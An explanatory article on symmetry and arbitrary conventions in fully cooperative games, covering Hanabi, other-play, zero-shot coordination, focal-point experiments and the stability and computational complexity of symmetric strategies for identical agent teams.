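# Symmetric strategies in cooperative games and learned communication protocols between AI systems

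## What do symmetry, convention and protocol mean in a cooperative game?

In a fully cooperative game, several players act separately and all receive the same payoff. Game theorists also use "cooperative game" in the separate study of coalitions and how they divide their gains. Players with a common payoff have nothing to bargain over, but they can still fail to coordinate. Each player's best action depends on what the others do, and there may be several good ways of playing together that work badly if players follow different ones.

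Artificial agents that learn such games by trial and error usually find one of those ways. If they need to share information, they also settle on signals for it, many of which are arbitrary results of training. For example, a blue hint comes to mean "play your second card" when a red one would have worked as well. An agent that learned the game elsewhere has no way to know what the blue hint means. In *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) called the task of working with an independently trained partner at the first meeting zero-shot coordination. They proposed that agents prepare for it by not choosing arbitrarily between options that are equivalent in the structure of the game.

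### Common payoffs and hidden information

A common-payoff game has a set of players, a set of actions for each player, and a function that assigns a number to every combination of actions. Every player receives that number. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Computing Game Symmetries and Equilibria That Respect Them*, call these team games and point out that the players can achieve the best outcome without randomising. A single planner who controls every player can therefore find a best combination of actions by looking for the largest entry in the payoff table. Two planners who control one player each can both do this correctly and still fail, because the largest entry may occur more than once and they may choose different occurrences.

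Most games in this literature unfold over time, with some information hidden from each player. The standard model for them is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. At each step, the world is in a state s, and each agent receives its own observation of that state and chooses an action. The joint action a moves the world to a new state s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a) and produces a shared reward R(s, a). Agent i cannot access the state itself, only its history τᵢ of observations and actions so far. Its policy πᵢ gives the probability of each action after each history. A joint policy π = (π₁, …, πₙ) consists of one policy per agent, and J(π) is the team's expected total reward under it, sometimes with later rewards slightly discounted. A one-shot payoff table is the special case with one state and one step. In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*,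 Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) apply the same model to agents built on large language models, which receive the rules as text.

When an agent's actions inform its partners, its policy is also half of a protocol. A protocol combines a mapping from what the sender knows to messages with a mapping from messages to what the receiver does. One cannot judge a protocol message by message because, as *The Hanabi Challenge* (Bard, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) explains, the right response to a signal depends on all the other situations in which the sender would have used it.

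### The rules of Hanabi

Bard and colleagues proposed the card game Hanabi as a test bed for this kind of problem, and many of the experiments on coordination between strangers have used it since. Two to five players build five stacks of cards, one for each colour (red, green, blue, yellow and white), numbered from 1 up to 5. The deck has 50 cards. Each colour has three 1s, two each of the 2s, 3s and 4s, and one 5. Players hold five cards each, or four in larger groups, facing outwards so that everyone sees every hand except their own.

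On each turn a player does one of three things:

- Give a hint. The player names a colour or a rank and points out all the cards in one teammate's hand that match it. The teammate must hold at least one such card, and the hint uses up one of the team's eight hint tokens.
- Discard a card, which wins back a token.
- Play a card. If it is the next one in its colour it joins the stack, and completing a stack also wins back a token. If not, the team loses the card and one of its three lives.

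The game ends when the team completes all five stacks or loses its third life, or when each player has had one last turn after the deck runs out. The team scores one point for each card in the stacks, so the maximum is 25. Under the published rules, a team that loses its third life scores zero, but in much of the research it keeps its points. Scores from two papers are comparable only if they were calculated the same way.

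Bard and colleagues calculate that a team can give at most 29 hints per game: eight from the starting tokens, up to 17 from discards, and four from completed stacks. That is too few to identify the colour and rank of all 25 cards that the team wants to play. A team that aims for a high score therefore has to use hints to convey more than their literal content. It can also convey information through plays and discards, since every player sees them.

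### Grounded information and conventions

*Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) uses the example of a hint with two layers of meaning. A player points at a teammate's card and calls it green. The card must be green, because the rules do not allow false hints. This is grounded information, which an action reveals by the rules of the game, whatever the partner's strategy. If the two players have also agreed to name a card's colour only when the card is playable, the teammate can infer that the green card is safe to play. That inference relies on a convention, a regularity that gives an action a meaning beyond its direct effect because partners expect it. The inference has no basis with a partner who never joined the agreement.

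To tell the two apart, imagine that the hint came from a player who picks moves at random. The card would still be green, and nothing would follow about whether to play it. The formal definition in *Off-Belief Learning* works the same way. A player's grounded belief weighs each possible course of the game τ by its prior probability and by the chance that it would have produced what the player has observed:

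B(τ | τᵢ) ∝ P(τ) × ∏ₜ P(oₜ | τ)

The formula has no factor for how likely the partner was to make the moves it did. Grounded information can still include more than a hint states directly. A hint that identifies the red cards in a hand also establishes that the other cards are not red.

Conventions can work without a signal. If players expect a hint whenever a teammate holds a playable card, the absence of a hint is informative too. Conventions can also build on one another. Once a team expects its members to play any card a hint marks as playable, a member who holds back can indicate that something else is more urgent.

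A newcomer could work out the rationale for some conventions. Bard and colleagues report that human beginners, in their first game and without any agreement, will play a card that a hint has only partly identified, because they reason that a teammate was unlikely to have used a token on it otherwise. A newcomer could never work out "blue means play your second card" by thinking about the rules, because it has no such rationale.

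### Self-play, cross-play and a game with three actions

In self-play, agents train and take their tests with the same partners. The self-play score of a joint policy π is simply J(π). For cross-play, one takes teams from separate training runs and exchanges their members. With two players and two joint policies π and ρ, each policy supplies the first player in one game and the second player in the other:

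XP(π, ρ) = ½ [ J(π₁, ρ₂) + J(ρ₁, π₂) ]

*Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues, 2026) gives the version that researchers now use for a whole batch of runs. The gap is the average self-play score minus the average cross-play score over all pairs of different runs. If it is small, the agents do about as well with agents from other runs as with their training partners. A large gap indicates that they rely on arbitrary conventions from training. The gap doesn't measure how well the agents play, since agents that act purely at random also have no gap, so researchers need the scores as well.

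Most papers simulate strangers by running a single program several times and changing only the random seed, the number that fixes the chance elements of training, but real strangers would have written different programs. Wolski and colleagues tested whether this shortcut gives misleading results. They built 22 variants of other-play, a method that trains a policy with randomly relabelled copies of itself, by changing the network architecture and details of the training code. They trained eight policies with each variant in a cooperative game named Yokai, then dropped eleven variants that played poorly even in self-play. Among the rest, the average cross-play score was 4.89 within a variant and 4.85 between variants, a difference well inside the margin of error. This suggests that the shortcut is reasonable, though the evidence covers only one game and one method.

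*High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs* (Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2025) includes a game that shows how a gap arises and is small enough to check by hand. Two players each choose one of three actions at the same time, and both receive the payoff in the table.

| | Player 2: first | Player 2: second | Player 2: third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1: first | 2 | −2 | 1 |
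| Player 1: second | −2 | 2 | 1 |
| Player 1: third | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In self-play, the two best solutions are for both players to take the first action or for both to take the second, and either way they earn 2. If players from teams with different solutions meet, they earn −2. The payoffs favour neither solution, so a large population of independently trained teams will divide about evenly between them. A player paired with one from another team in that population matches half the time, for an average of ½ × 2 + ½ × (−2) = 0. The gap between self-play and cross-play is therefore 2. In a small population the cross-play average is slightly lower, because teams are not paired with themselves. With ten teams divided five and five, each meets four teams with the same solution and five with the other, for an average of −2/9.

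The third action earns 1 whatever the partner does, so a team that settles on it scores 1 both with itself and with everyone else. Successful self-play training never leads to this action, because a team can score 2 with itself.

### Respecting and breaking a symmetry

The two rival solutions exist because the game has a symmetry. Exchange the names "first" and "second" for both players, and the table of payoffs is exactly what it was. (The exchange has to cover both players. If only one player's actions change names, pairs that used to earn 2 now earn −2.) In a Dec-POMDP a symmetry φ is a relabelling of states, actions and observations that leaves the rules and the rewards unchanged:

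P(φ(s′) | φ(s), φ(a)) = P(s′ | s, a) and R(φ(s), φ(a)) = R(s, a)

The same condition holds for the observations. Hu and colleagues illustrate it in the 2020 paper with a robot whose goal is at the centre of a room. If one mirrors the room from top to bottom and swaps the robot's "up" and "down" actions, the problem stays the same.

A relabelling also maps each policy to a policy. If π takes action a after history τ with some probability, then the relabelled policy φ(π) takes φ(a) after φ(τ) with the same probability. A policy respects the symmetries of the game, or is equivariant, if φ(π) = π for every symmetry φ. Otherwise it breaks a symmetry, which means that it favours one of several options that the structure of the game does not distinguish. In the three-action game, the relabelling turns "both take the first action" into "both take the second", so these two policies break the symmetry.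 It leaves "both take the third" unchanged, so that policy respects the symmetry.

For one-shot games, Tewolde and colleagues use an equivalent test. Two actions belong to the same orbit if some symmetry maps one to the other. A combination of strategies respects the symmetries exactly when all the actions in an orbit have the same probability. In the three-action game, both players must therefore give the first and second actions the same probability p and the third action probability 1 − 2p. Both avoid the third action with probability (2p)² = 4p², and in those cases matches and mismatches are equally likely, so their payoffs average to 0. In all other cases the payoff is 1. The expected payoff is 1 − 4p², which is largest at p = 0, so the best the two players can do under this constraint is to always take the third action.

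A symmetry-respecting policy can still use the labels. *Equivariant Networks for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Muglich, Schroeder de Witt et al., 2022) distinguishes an invariant policy, whose action stays the same when the colours are relabelled, from an equivariant one, whose action changes along with the colours. For example, a Hanabi player who names red when a teammate's red 1 is playable, and blue in the corresponding situation for a blue 1, uses colours without breaking symmetry. The player may also treat red and blue differently once play has made them different. The relabelling applies to whole histories, so a policy may respond one way to a red 2 when the red stack has been started and another way to a blue 2 when the blue stack has not, provided that it would do the reverse if the blue stack had been started and the red had not.

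The convention "a blue hint means play your second card" is not symmetric if other colours have other meanings. Swapping blue and red turns it into "a red hint means play your second card", a different policy that a separate training run could just as easily have produced. In 2020, Hu and colleagues observed a clash between two agents' conventions, in which one agent hinted the fifth colour to mean "discard your first card" and its partner took the hint to mean "play your second card".

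### Symmetries between players

A symmetry can also exchange the players, which the relabellings so far have not done. Tewolde and colleagues call a symmetry player-separable if it keeps the players fixed and renames only their actions, and a player symmetry if it exchanges players and keeps the action names. The three-action game has both kinds. Its table stays the same when rows and columns are swapped, so neither player has a special role.

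In some games, the players can change places only if actions are also renamed. In Matching Pennies, a game of pure conflict, one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ. The players can change places only if one of them also swaps heads and tails.

Researchers have not always counted symmetries between players. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) notes that the 2020 definition omits them, and its own definition allows a relabelling to permute the players along with everything else. The difference matters even in the three-action game. Suppose player 1 always takes the third action while player 2 tosses a coin to choose between the first and the second. The team earns 1, and renaming the actions leaves its joint policy unchanged, so this is one of the best symmetry-respecting policies under the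 2020 definition. Swapping the players' roles gives another.

Players from these two teams can be paired in two seatings. In one, both take the third action and earn 1. In the other, both toss coins and earn 0 on average. The cross-play score is therefore ½, although each team scores 1 in self-play and neither has broken the symmetry between the actions. If the policy must also stay the same when the players are swapped, both players have to use the same strategy. This rules out the two lopsided teams, so everyone takes the third action.

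### Colours and ranks in Hanabi

Muglich and colleagues identify the symmetries of Hanabi with the permutations of the card colours. Every colour has the same ten cards and the same rules, so renaming the five colours leaves the game unchanged. There are 5! = 120 such renamings, including the one that changes nothing. Hu and colleagues add the condition in their 2020 paper that the players must have no side information about the colours. If all the players knew that the rulebook lists red first, for example, the order of that list would be a shared label that singles out red, even though the rewards are the same for every colour.

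Unlike the colours, the ranks cannot be swapped without changing the game. Each colour has three 1s and only one 5, which separates those two ranks from the rest. The 2s, 3s and 4s come in equal numbers, but they are not interchangeable either, because each colour must be played in ascending order. A team can therefore give a hint of "1" a special role at the start of the game without making an arbitrary choice. Bard and colleagues describe a typical game as opening this way, with hints that point out the 1s, which their holders then play. Giving "blue" a special role would be arbitrary, because any of the other four colours would work equally well.

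## Why should teammates who cannot agree beforehand avoid arbitrary choices?

Hu and colleagues imagine several designers whose agents will have to work together in situations that nobody can list in advance, such as self-driving cars from different firms meeting in unfamiliar traffic. The designers cannot agree on a convention for every situation, but they can agree on a learning rule, a procedure that takes the description of a game and returns a policy. Their problem is which learning rule to choose.

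The answer rests on five premises:

- The players have a common payoff, so each wants whatever is best for the team.
- They cannot agree on a policy for the particular game before they play it.
- They share no labels, so one player's names for the options mean nothing to the other.
- Both reason by the same rule, and both know this.
- Both know the symmetries of the game.

Suppose a player settles on one of several options that are interchangeable under a symmetry of the game. Nothing in the game favours that option over the others, so a partner who reasons the same way is equally likely to settle on any of them. Since neither player can control which one the other picks, each should adopt the policy that scores highest on average when the partner follows a randomly relabelled version of it.

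### The lever game

Hu and colleagues illustrate the argument with two strangers who each pull one of ten levers without seeing the other's choice. If they pull the same lever, the team earns that lever's reward. Otherwise it earns nothing. When all ten levers have a reward of 1, the strangers can only pick at random, and they earn 1/10 on average.

Now suppose one lever pays 0.9 and the other nine still pay 1. Players who aim for 1 must choose among nine interchangeable levers, so they match one time in nine and earn 1/9 on average, or about 0.11. The 0.9 lever is unique, so both players can identify it from the payoffs alone. If both pull it, they earn 0.9, much more than they could expect when all ten levers paid 1.

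The players gain nothing by hedging. If each pulls the 0.9 lever with probability q and otherwise picks one of the nine at random, the expected payoff is

0.9q² + (1 − q)²/9

At q = ½ this is about 0.25, and it is highest at q = 1, where both players always pull the 0.9 lever.

Successful self-play never settles on the 0.9 lever, for the same reason that it never settles on the third action in the three-action game. When Hu and colleagues trained agents on the lever game, self-play agents earned 1 with their training partners but failed to coordinate with agents from other runs, while other-play agents earned 0.9 with both.

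### The other-play objective

Let Φ be the set of symmetries of a two-player game. Self-play looks for the joint policy π with the highest J(π₁, π₂). Other-play looks for the joint policy with the highest value of

J_OP(π) = E_φ J(π₁, φ(π₂))

where E_φ is the average over symmetries φ drawn from Φ with equal probability. If both players pull the same 1.0 lever, their self-play score is 1, but their other-play value is only 1/9, because the relabelling moves player 2's choice to each of the nine levers equally often. If both pull the 0.9 lever, they score 0.9 on either measure.

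The formula relabels only player 2's half of the policy. Hu and colleagues prove that the value would be the same if both players drew relabellings independently. Let π_Φ be the joint policy in which each player draws a symmetry at random before the game, applies it to their own half of π, and follows the result throughout. The proof needs two facts. First, relabelling both halves in the same way leaves the score unchanged, because a symmetry preserves the rules and the rewards. Second, combining every symmetry in Φ with one fixed symmetry gives back the whole of Φ in a different order, much as a shuffled deck is no less random after one more cut. Then:

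J_OP(π) = E_φ₂ J(π₁, φ₂(π₂))

= E_φ₁,φ₂ J(φ₁(π₁), φ₁φ₂(π₂))

= E_φ₁,φ₂ J(φ₁(π₁), φ₂(π₂))

= J(π_Φ)

The second line applies an extra random symmetry φ₁ to both halves, which the first fact allows. For any given φ₁, the combination φ₁φ₂ is equally likely to be any member of Φ, so φ₂ alone can replace it in the third line. The last line is the definition of π_Φ.

This result matters because strangers without shared labels end up playing such independent mixtures. Treutlein and colleagues formalize this as the label-free coordination game. Each designer receives a copy of the game with randomly shuffled names, trains a team on it, and enters one member of that team in the real game. If a learning rule returns one of the 1.0 levers, the shuffling makes it equally likely to be any of the nine such levers. So no pair of learning rules can earn more than the best π_Φ, the policy that other-play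 looks for.

Hu and colleagues conclude that other-play is the best equilibrium among learning rules, meaning the best of those where neither designer could gain by being the only one to switch rules. Other-play is an equilibrium because it chooses both players' halves of the policy together to maximize its objective, so changing one half cannot raise it. The proof assumes that only one policy reaches the maximum, but Treutlein and colleagues found that in some games more than one does.

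### Harsanyi and Selten's requirement

Game theorists had required solutions to ignore labels decades earlier, while working on a different problem. Many games have several Nash equilibria, combinations of strategies in which no player gains by changing strategy alone. In *A General Theory of Equilibrium Selection in Games* (1988), the economists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten set out to select one equilibrium for every game. They required that if two games differ only in their labels, their solutions differ only in those labels. The solution must therefore respect every symmetry of the game.

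Faillo, Smerilli and Sugden (2017), in *Bounded best-response and collective-optimality reasoning in coordination games*, explain the reason for the invariance requirement. Pure game theory conventionally assumes that players have no common language for their strategies apart from the mathematical properties of the payoffs, so a recommendation cannot single out one of two strategies that fit the same description. In their example, two players choose among three options, and matching pays each of them 10, 10 or 9, depending on the option. Since invariance prevents a recommendation from singling out either 10, the best it can do with those two options is to have each player pick between them with equal probability, which earns 5 on average. Harsanyi and Selten also held that rational players reject an equilibrium if another one is better for everybody, a principle called payoff dominance. Together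 the two principles select the 9, the same choice that other-play makes in the lever game.

Which strategies invariance rules out depends on what counts as a symmetry. Treutlein and colleagues compare other-play with Harsanyi and Selten's framework in a two-round game with ten identical levers. Players score 1 for a match and lose 1 for a mismatch, and both see the first-round choices before the second round. In other-play, a relabelling applies to the whole game, so a lever that both players pulled in the first round remains distinct from the other nine, and they can pull it again. In Harsanyi and Selten's framework, each decision point has its own set of actions, so a symmetry may rename the levers afresh in the second round. The first-round choices then give no reason to prefer any lever.

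Random choice earns 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8 per round, so the invariant solution in Harsanyi and Selten's sense averages −1.6 over the game. Under other-play, the first round also averages −0.8. In the second round, the one pair in ten that matched earns 1 by repeating its choice. The other pairs choose between the two levers already pulled and break even on average, so the total averages −0.7. The invariant solution scores lower because Harsanyi and Selten's broader notion of symmetry prevents players from using a cue that both have seen.

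### Which principles count as purely rational?

Invariance rules out some ways of playing, but those that remain are not necessarily reasonable. Goranko, Kuusisto and Rönnholm (2017), in *Rational coordination with no communication or conventions*, asked how well players can coordinate by reasoning alone. In their games, the players choose once, at the same time, and either all win or all lose. They might come from different galaxies, but they know the structure of the game and that they share a goal.

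A way of playing is called structural if it does not depend on the names of the options or the players. A purely rational principle has to be structural, and it also has to be one that rational players should follow in every game of this kind. The second condition excludes many structural policies. For example, always choosing an option that wins against a prime number of the partner's options looks like an odd convention.

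The simplest principles on their list require no thought about other players: never choose an option that is certain to lose, and take one that is certain to win. A stronger principle is to choose an option that is at least as good as every alternative, whatever the others do. They illustrate it with three robbers who have to split up before they can agree how to enter a bakery. Casper carries a crowbar, which opens the front door. Jonathan carries a lantern, which they need for the dark basement. Jesper has the ladder, which they need either way. Casper can only help at the front door and Jonathan only in the basement, so each goes where he can help. Jesper then succeeds wherever he goes, and the robbers have coordinated without appealing to symmetry.

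Players can go further by discarding any option that is never better than another and sometimes worse, then repeating the process on the assumption that everyone else does the same. But some games contain no such options. Suppose each player has four options. The fourth wins only if the partner also chooses the fourth, and each of the first three wins against two of the partner's first three. A player who counts winning combinations will choose one of the first three. But those three are interchangeable, and two players who choose among them at random win only two times in three, whereas they always win if both choose the fourth.

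To cover such cases, Goranko and colleagues add a symmetry principle. Players should avoid an option, if they can, when every combination that includes it could become a losing one if players swapped their choices for equivalent options. Their justification is the same as the one for other-play. Any reason to choose an option is equally a reason to choose its equivalents, so players who rely on such an option cannot count on winning.

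No structural principle solves a game with two interchangeable levers. Goranko and colleagues characterise all the games that no such principle can solve, and they prove that a single structural way of playing solves every other game. They construct it by writing each game as strings of binary digits, taking the smallest string, and then choosing the first suitable combination in that string's ordering. This method does not depend on the original names, but it is still a convention.

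Goranko and colleagues also found cases they could not classify. In one, each player has three options. The first wins only with the partner's first, while the second and third each win with either the partner's second or third. A player might choose from the larger group because it contains more ways to win, or choose the first option because it belongs to the only winning combination of its kind. Either rule works if both players follow it, but the team loses if they follow different ones. The researchers conclude that the boundary of pure rationality is uncertain. Two players who respect every symmetry can therefore still fail to coordinate, so the assumption that they reason by the same rule has to include more than respect for symmetry.

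### Partners who reason differently

In the lever game, following the advice to pull the 0.9 lever earns nothing with a stranger trained by self-play, because that stranger pulls one of the nine 1.0 levers. Pulling a 1.0 lever at random earns 1/9 on average. Treutlein and colleagues point out that an agent trained to do well with a population of self-play agents would learn to choose at random among the nine.

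A player can have good reason to pull the 0.9 lever without being certain that the partner reasons the same way. Suppose a share r of possible partners pull the 0.9 lever and the rest are spread evenly over the other nine. The 0.9 lever is the better choice if 0.9r > (1 − r)/9, which holds once r exceeds about 11%. The threshold is low because two players who both aim for 1 have nine levers to choose from and will probably pick different ones. In the game that pays 10, 10 or 9, choosing 9 is better if 9r > 5(1 − r), which holds once r exceeds about 36%.

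Faillo and colleagues tested that second game on 126 students at the University of Trento. Each student saw three circles of the same colour showing the payoffs in euros, and clicked on one. If two students clicked on the same circle, each received the amount it showed. Only 13.5% chose the 9. The others split between the two 10s, and slightly favoured certain positions on the screen, but too weakly to help them coordinate much. Based on the published counts, two randomly chosen participants who saw the same layout would have earned about €4 each on average, compared with €9 if everyone had chosen the 9. But no student could have done better by switching to the 9 alone, because so few others chose it that it would have paid only about €1.20 on average.

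The students could generally find the odd one out. When it paid 11 instead of 9, 96% chose it. In another version, one circle paid the first player 11 and the second 9, another paid the reverse, and the third paid both players 10. In that game, 88.9% chose the equal split. The students seem to have missed the unique option mainly when it looked worse than the alternatives.

Faillo and colleagues explain the pattern by two modes of reasoning. In team reasoning, people ask which combination of choices is best for the players together, which leads to the 9. In level-k reasoning, they choose the best reply to an imagined partner who picks at random, or to one who is a step more sophisticated, which leads to a 10. Most of the students acted in line with level-k reasoning in some games and with team reasoning in others. Context may also matter. Faillo and colleagues describe two earlier experiments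 by Bardsley and colleagues with four options at 10 and one at 9. In Amsterdam large majorities chose the 9, but in Nottingham the choices were spread about evenly over all five. The suspected cause is that other tasks in the Amsterdam session had drawn attention to odd ones out.

These results concern people who had not agreed on how to reason, so they do not count against designers who have adopted the same learning rule. But they suggest that an agent should not expect untrained human partners to pull the 0.9 lever.

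### Partners who share labels

People can often coordinate even when the argument from symmetry implies that they can't, because real options come with names, positions and associations. The economist Thomas Schelling discussed such cases in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) and called the resulting solutions focal points. People asked to write down any whole number give widely varying answers, but 1 is a natural choice when they have to match a partner. Schelling's explanation is that the positive whole numbers have no single favourite but do have a single smallest member. The payoff is the same for matching on 1 or on 7, but players can tell the two apart by an ordering they both know.

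Mehta, Starmer and Sugden (1994), in *The Nature of Salience*, tested whether people deliberately look for answers that others will also choose. One group answered open questions, such as naming any day of the year, with no reward for matching. Another group was rewarded for matching. People in the second group considered what others would choose instead of just giving the first answer that came to mind. According to *Focal points in experimental bargaining games*, later experiments have widely replicated the finding that people easily identify focal points when every match pays the same.

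A shared label can make a 1.0 lever the better choice. If a sign on one of the 1.0 levers sent every player to it, the team would earn 1, which is 0.1 more than it would earn by ignoring the sign. But the sign would have to be very reliable. If each player follows it with probability q and otherwise picks one of the other eight 1.0 levers at random, they match with probability q² + (1 − q)²/8, which exceeds 0.9 only when q is above about 0.95. Faillo and colleagues derive almost the same threshold for their game with payoffs of 10, 10 and 9.

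Labels also work less well when players do not share the same payoffs. Faillo and colleagues recount an experiment in which students at the University of Chicago chose between "Sears Tower" and "AT&T Building". The students coordinated well when matching on either building paid everyone the same, but they did no better than chance when each player stood to gain slightly more from a different match. In later bargaining experiments, conflicts of interest reduced coordination, but it stayed better than chance.

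The absence of labels also makes it plausible that designers could agree on a learning rule without thereby agreeing on a policy. Goranko and colleagues point out that players with common names for their options could agree once to always choose the alphabetically first winning combination, and they would win every winnable game. Whether designers have such common names depends on the application. Two car makers already share the words "left" and "right", and agents built on language models may receive the same option names in the same order.

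### Symmetries that are unknown or inexact

Other-play needs Φ, the set of the game's symmetries, before training starts, and Hu and colleagues assume that it comes with the game. For Hanabi, a person can write it down. Tewolde and colleagues prove that finding the symmetries of a payoff table is, in general, as hard as finding those of a graph, a network of points and links. The task is easier if one looks only for symmetries that swap players without renaming their actions.

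The definition of a symmetry also requires payoffs to match exactly. Tewolde and colleagues discuss a game in which two players earn 12 if they both choose yellow, both blue or both green, and 10 if they both choose red. The best symmetry-respecting choice is red, since choosing randomly among the other three colours earns only 4 on average. If the three payoffs of 12 become 11.9, 12 and 12.1, the symmetry disappears, and two players who know the exact figures can both choose the colour worth 12.1. But if each player has estimated the payoffs separately, a small error can make them rank the three colours differently, and they will then match only by luck. Tewolde and colleagues cite an argument by the economist Eric van Damme that even the slightest uncertainty about the payoffs may justify both players choosing red. They leave a general theory of approximate symmetries to future work.

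## How do identical teammates coordinate while playing the same strategy?

Teammates can be interchangeable, just as levers and colours can, and a joint policy that respects this symmetry gives them the same strategy. This makes tasks that require different actions difficult, because the players need some way to decide who does what.

Agents often share a strategy even when nobody is trying to respect symmetry. A manufacturer may install one program in thousands of cars, and researchers who train teams of agents often give them all the same network. In *For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria*, Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2022) examined whether any member of such a team could do better by departing from the shared strategy.

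### Two taxis and a coin

Their main example has two self-driving taxis, Auto and Mobile, and two groups of passengers, one going home and the other going to work. Each taxi picks a group without knowing the other taxi's choice. The team earns 2 if the taxis choose different groups and 1 if they choose the same one, because one group then gets no ride.

Let Auto drive to work with probability p and Mobile with probability q. The team always earns 1, and it earns another 1 when the destinations differ:

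U(p, q) = 1 + p(1 − q) + q(1 − p)

With assigned roles, p = 1 and q = 0, and the team earns 2. If the taxis have to use the same strategy, then q = p and the payoff is 1 + 2p(1 − p). This is largest at p = ½, where each taxi tosses a fair coin and the team earns 1.5, half a point less than with assigned roles.

A coin that both taxis could see would not help, because both would respond to each outcome by the same rule, and no common rule earns more than 1.5. A shared signal can help in matching problems. In the colour game with three payoffs of 12 and one of 10, Tewolde and colleagues note that a coordinating device could pick one of the three better colours at random. The players would then earn 12 without favouring any of the three.

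Playing the same strategy lowers a team's score much more in some games than in others. Emmons and colleagues describe ten robots that each choose a, b or c. They earn 1 if all choose a, slightly more than 1 if exactly one chooses b and the other nine choose c, and nothing otherwise. Robots that share a strategy cannot assign one robot to choose b. If each chose b with probability 1/10 and c otherwise, exactly one would choose b only about 39% of the time. Their best shared strategy is to always choose a, which earns almost as much as assigning roles would.

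This kind of symmetry holds even when players face different situations, as long as a designer writes one program for all of them before knowing which situation each will face. Emmons and colleagues describe two robots that arrive at a resource only one can use. Each robot is equally likely to have a high need, worth 6 to the team if met, or a low need, worth 4, and neither knows the other's need. If both act cautiously, one gets the resource at random. If only one acts aggressively, that robot gets it. If both act aggressively, they destroy it.

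The best shared plan is to be cautious when the need is low and aggressive with probability 1/6 when it is high. With this plan, the team earns about 5.04 on average. (The paper reports 4.28, but its payoffs for the two levels of need average to 5.04.) If only one designated robot may be aggressive, and only when its need is high, the team earns 5.25. The gap is small because the robots' private information already gives them some reason to act differently.

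### Why one player cannot improve on a symmetric optimum

When Mobile tosses a fair coin, q = ½ and the payoff is 1.5 whatever Auto does, so Auto gains nothing by abandoning its own coin. Emmons and colleagues prove a general version of this result for all common-payoff games. Given any set of symmetries that exchange a game's players, a strategy profile is symmetric if players that those symmetries can exchange use the same strategy. If no small change that keeps the profile symmetric would raise the team's payoff, the profile is a Nash equilibrium, so no single player can raise the payoff by any change to its own strategy, small or large.

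The proof is by contradiction. Suppose one player could raise the payoff by g by switching to some action. Let that player and all those interchangeable with it, k players in total, each switch to the action with a small probability ε and otherwise play as before. The chance that exactly one of them switches is kε(1 − ε)ᵏ⁻¹, which is close to kε, and the payoff then rises by g, whichever player it was. The chance that two or more switch is at most ½k(k − 1)ε². Even if that costs the team a large amount L, the overall change is at least

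kε(1 − ε)ᵏ⁻¹g − ½k(k − 1)ε²L

The first term shrinks in proportion to ε and the second in proportion to ε², so the first outweighs the second when ε is small enough. A small symmetric change would therefore raise the payoff, which contradicts the starting assumption.

A common strategy can be an equilibrium without being optimal. Suppose both groups of passengers are so large that each needs both taxis, so the team earns 1 if the taxis choose the same group and 0 otherwise. Tossing coins is again an equilibrium, but it earns only ½ on average, less than any other common strategy.

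The theorem applies to whichever set of player symmetries one chooses to respect, and this choice can change the best result. In another example from the paper, a robot butler stands at each corner of a square, holding either food or drink. A group of guests at each corner can reach its own butler and the two adjacent ones. A group scores 2 if it can reach both food and drink, 1 if only drink, and 0 if only food. If all four butlers must use the same strategy, each should hold drink with probability 2 − √2, or about 0.59, and a group scores 1.66 on average. If only opposite butlers must use the same strategy, one pair can hold food and the other drink, and every group scores 2. But the butlers could arrive at this solution independently only if they had some way to tell which pair is which.

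The theorem implies that once training has reached a symmetric optimum, retraining a single agent while holding the others fixed cannot raise the team's reward. At least two agents have to change. Emmons and colleagues caution that in practice it may be impossible to check how close a trained policy is to such an optimum. If the players' payoffs differ from the common payoff by at most ε, no player can gain more than 2ε by deviating from the optimum.

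### When small joint changes undo a symmetric optimum

The team can't earn more if only one taxi changes the odds of its coin toss, but it can if both do. If Auto drives to work with probability ½ + ε and Mobile with probability ½ − ε, the team earns 1.5 + 2ε². Once Auto is even slightly more likely to drive to work than home, Mobile does best by always driving home.

A second theorem shows that, in a non-degenerate game, a symmetric optimum is stable under all small joint changes if and only if it is deterministic, meaning that no player randomises. "Non-degenerate" rules out certain ties in the payoffs. For example, when players randomise, the team's payoff must depend on which actions come up. The outcome where all the robots choose a is stable, since a robot that switches alone loses the whole reward.

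A game much like the three-action game shows why the theorem needs its condition. The team earns 1 if either player chooses the safe action. If both players take risks, they earn slightly more than 1 when they choose different risky actions and lose 10 when they choose the same one. The best common strategy is always to play safe, which is deterministic. If only one player deviates from it, the team still earns 1. But if both players shift slightly, each towards a different risky action, the team earns more on average.

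To find out how often optimal common strategies are unstable, Emmons and colleagues used GAMUT, a standard collection of game generators, to create 100 games for each combination of two to five players and two to five actions. When payoffs were random, the best symmetric solution they found involved randomising in 36% to 60% of games, depending on game size. It never involved randomising in games built to reward identical choices. Random payoffs are a poor model of real tasks, but the result suggests that instability also occurs outside specially constructed examples.

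The researchers also measured how much the instability could reduce payoffs. They changed the payoffs of the unstable games by infinitesimal amounts, chosen to do the most harm, so that the players no longer had exactly the same payoff. Then they let every player switch at once to the best reply to the others' old strategies. The average payoff fell by between 56% and 90%. For example, if each taxi had a tiny extra reason to drive to work, both would go there, and the team would earn 1 instead of 1.5.

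### How hard it is to find symmetric solutions

A planner who must respect symmetries can face a much harder task than looking up the largest entry in the payoff table, because the best permitted profile may involve randomising, which requires a search over probabilities. Tewolde and colleagues worked out how hard several versions of the problem are.

| Task | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| Find a game's symmetries, including those that rename actions | As hard as finding the symmetries of a graph |
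| Find only the symmetries that exchange players and keep action names | Polynomial time |
| Find an equilibrium that respects given symmetries, common payoff | CLS-complete |
| The same, with arbitrary payoffs | PPAD-complete |
| The same, with two players whose interests are opposed | Polynomial time, even if the symmetries are unknown |
| The same, when the symmetries leave a fixed number of orbits | Polynomial time |

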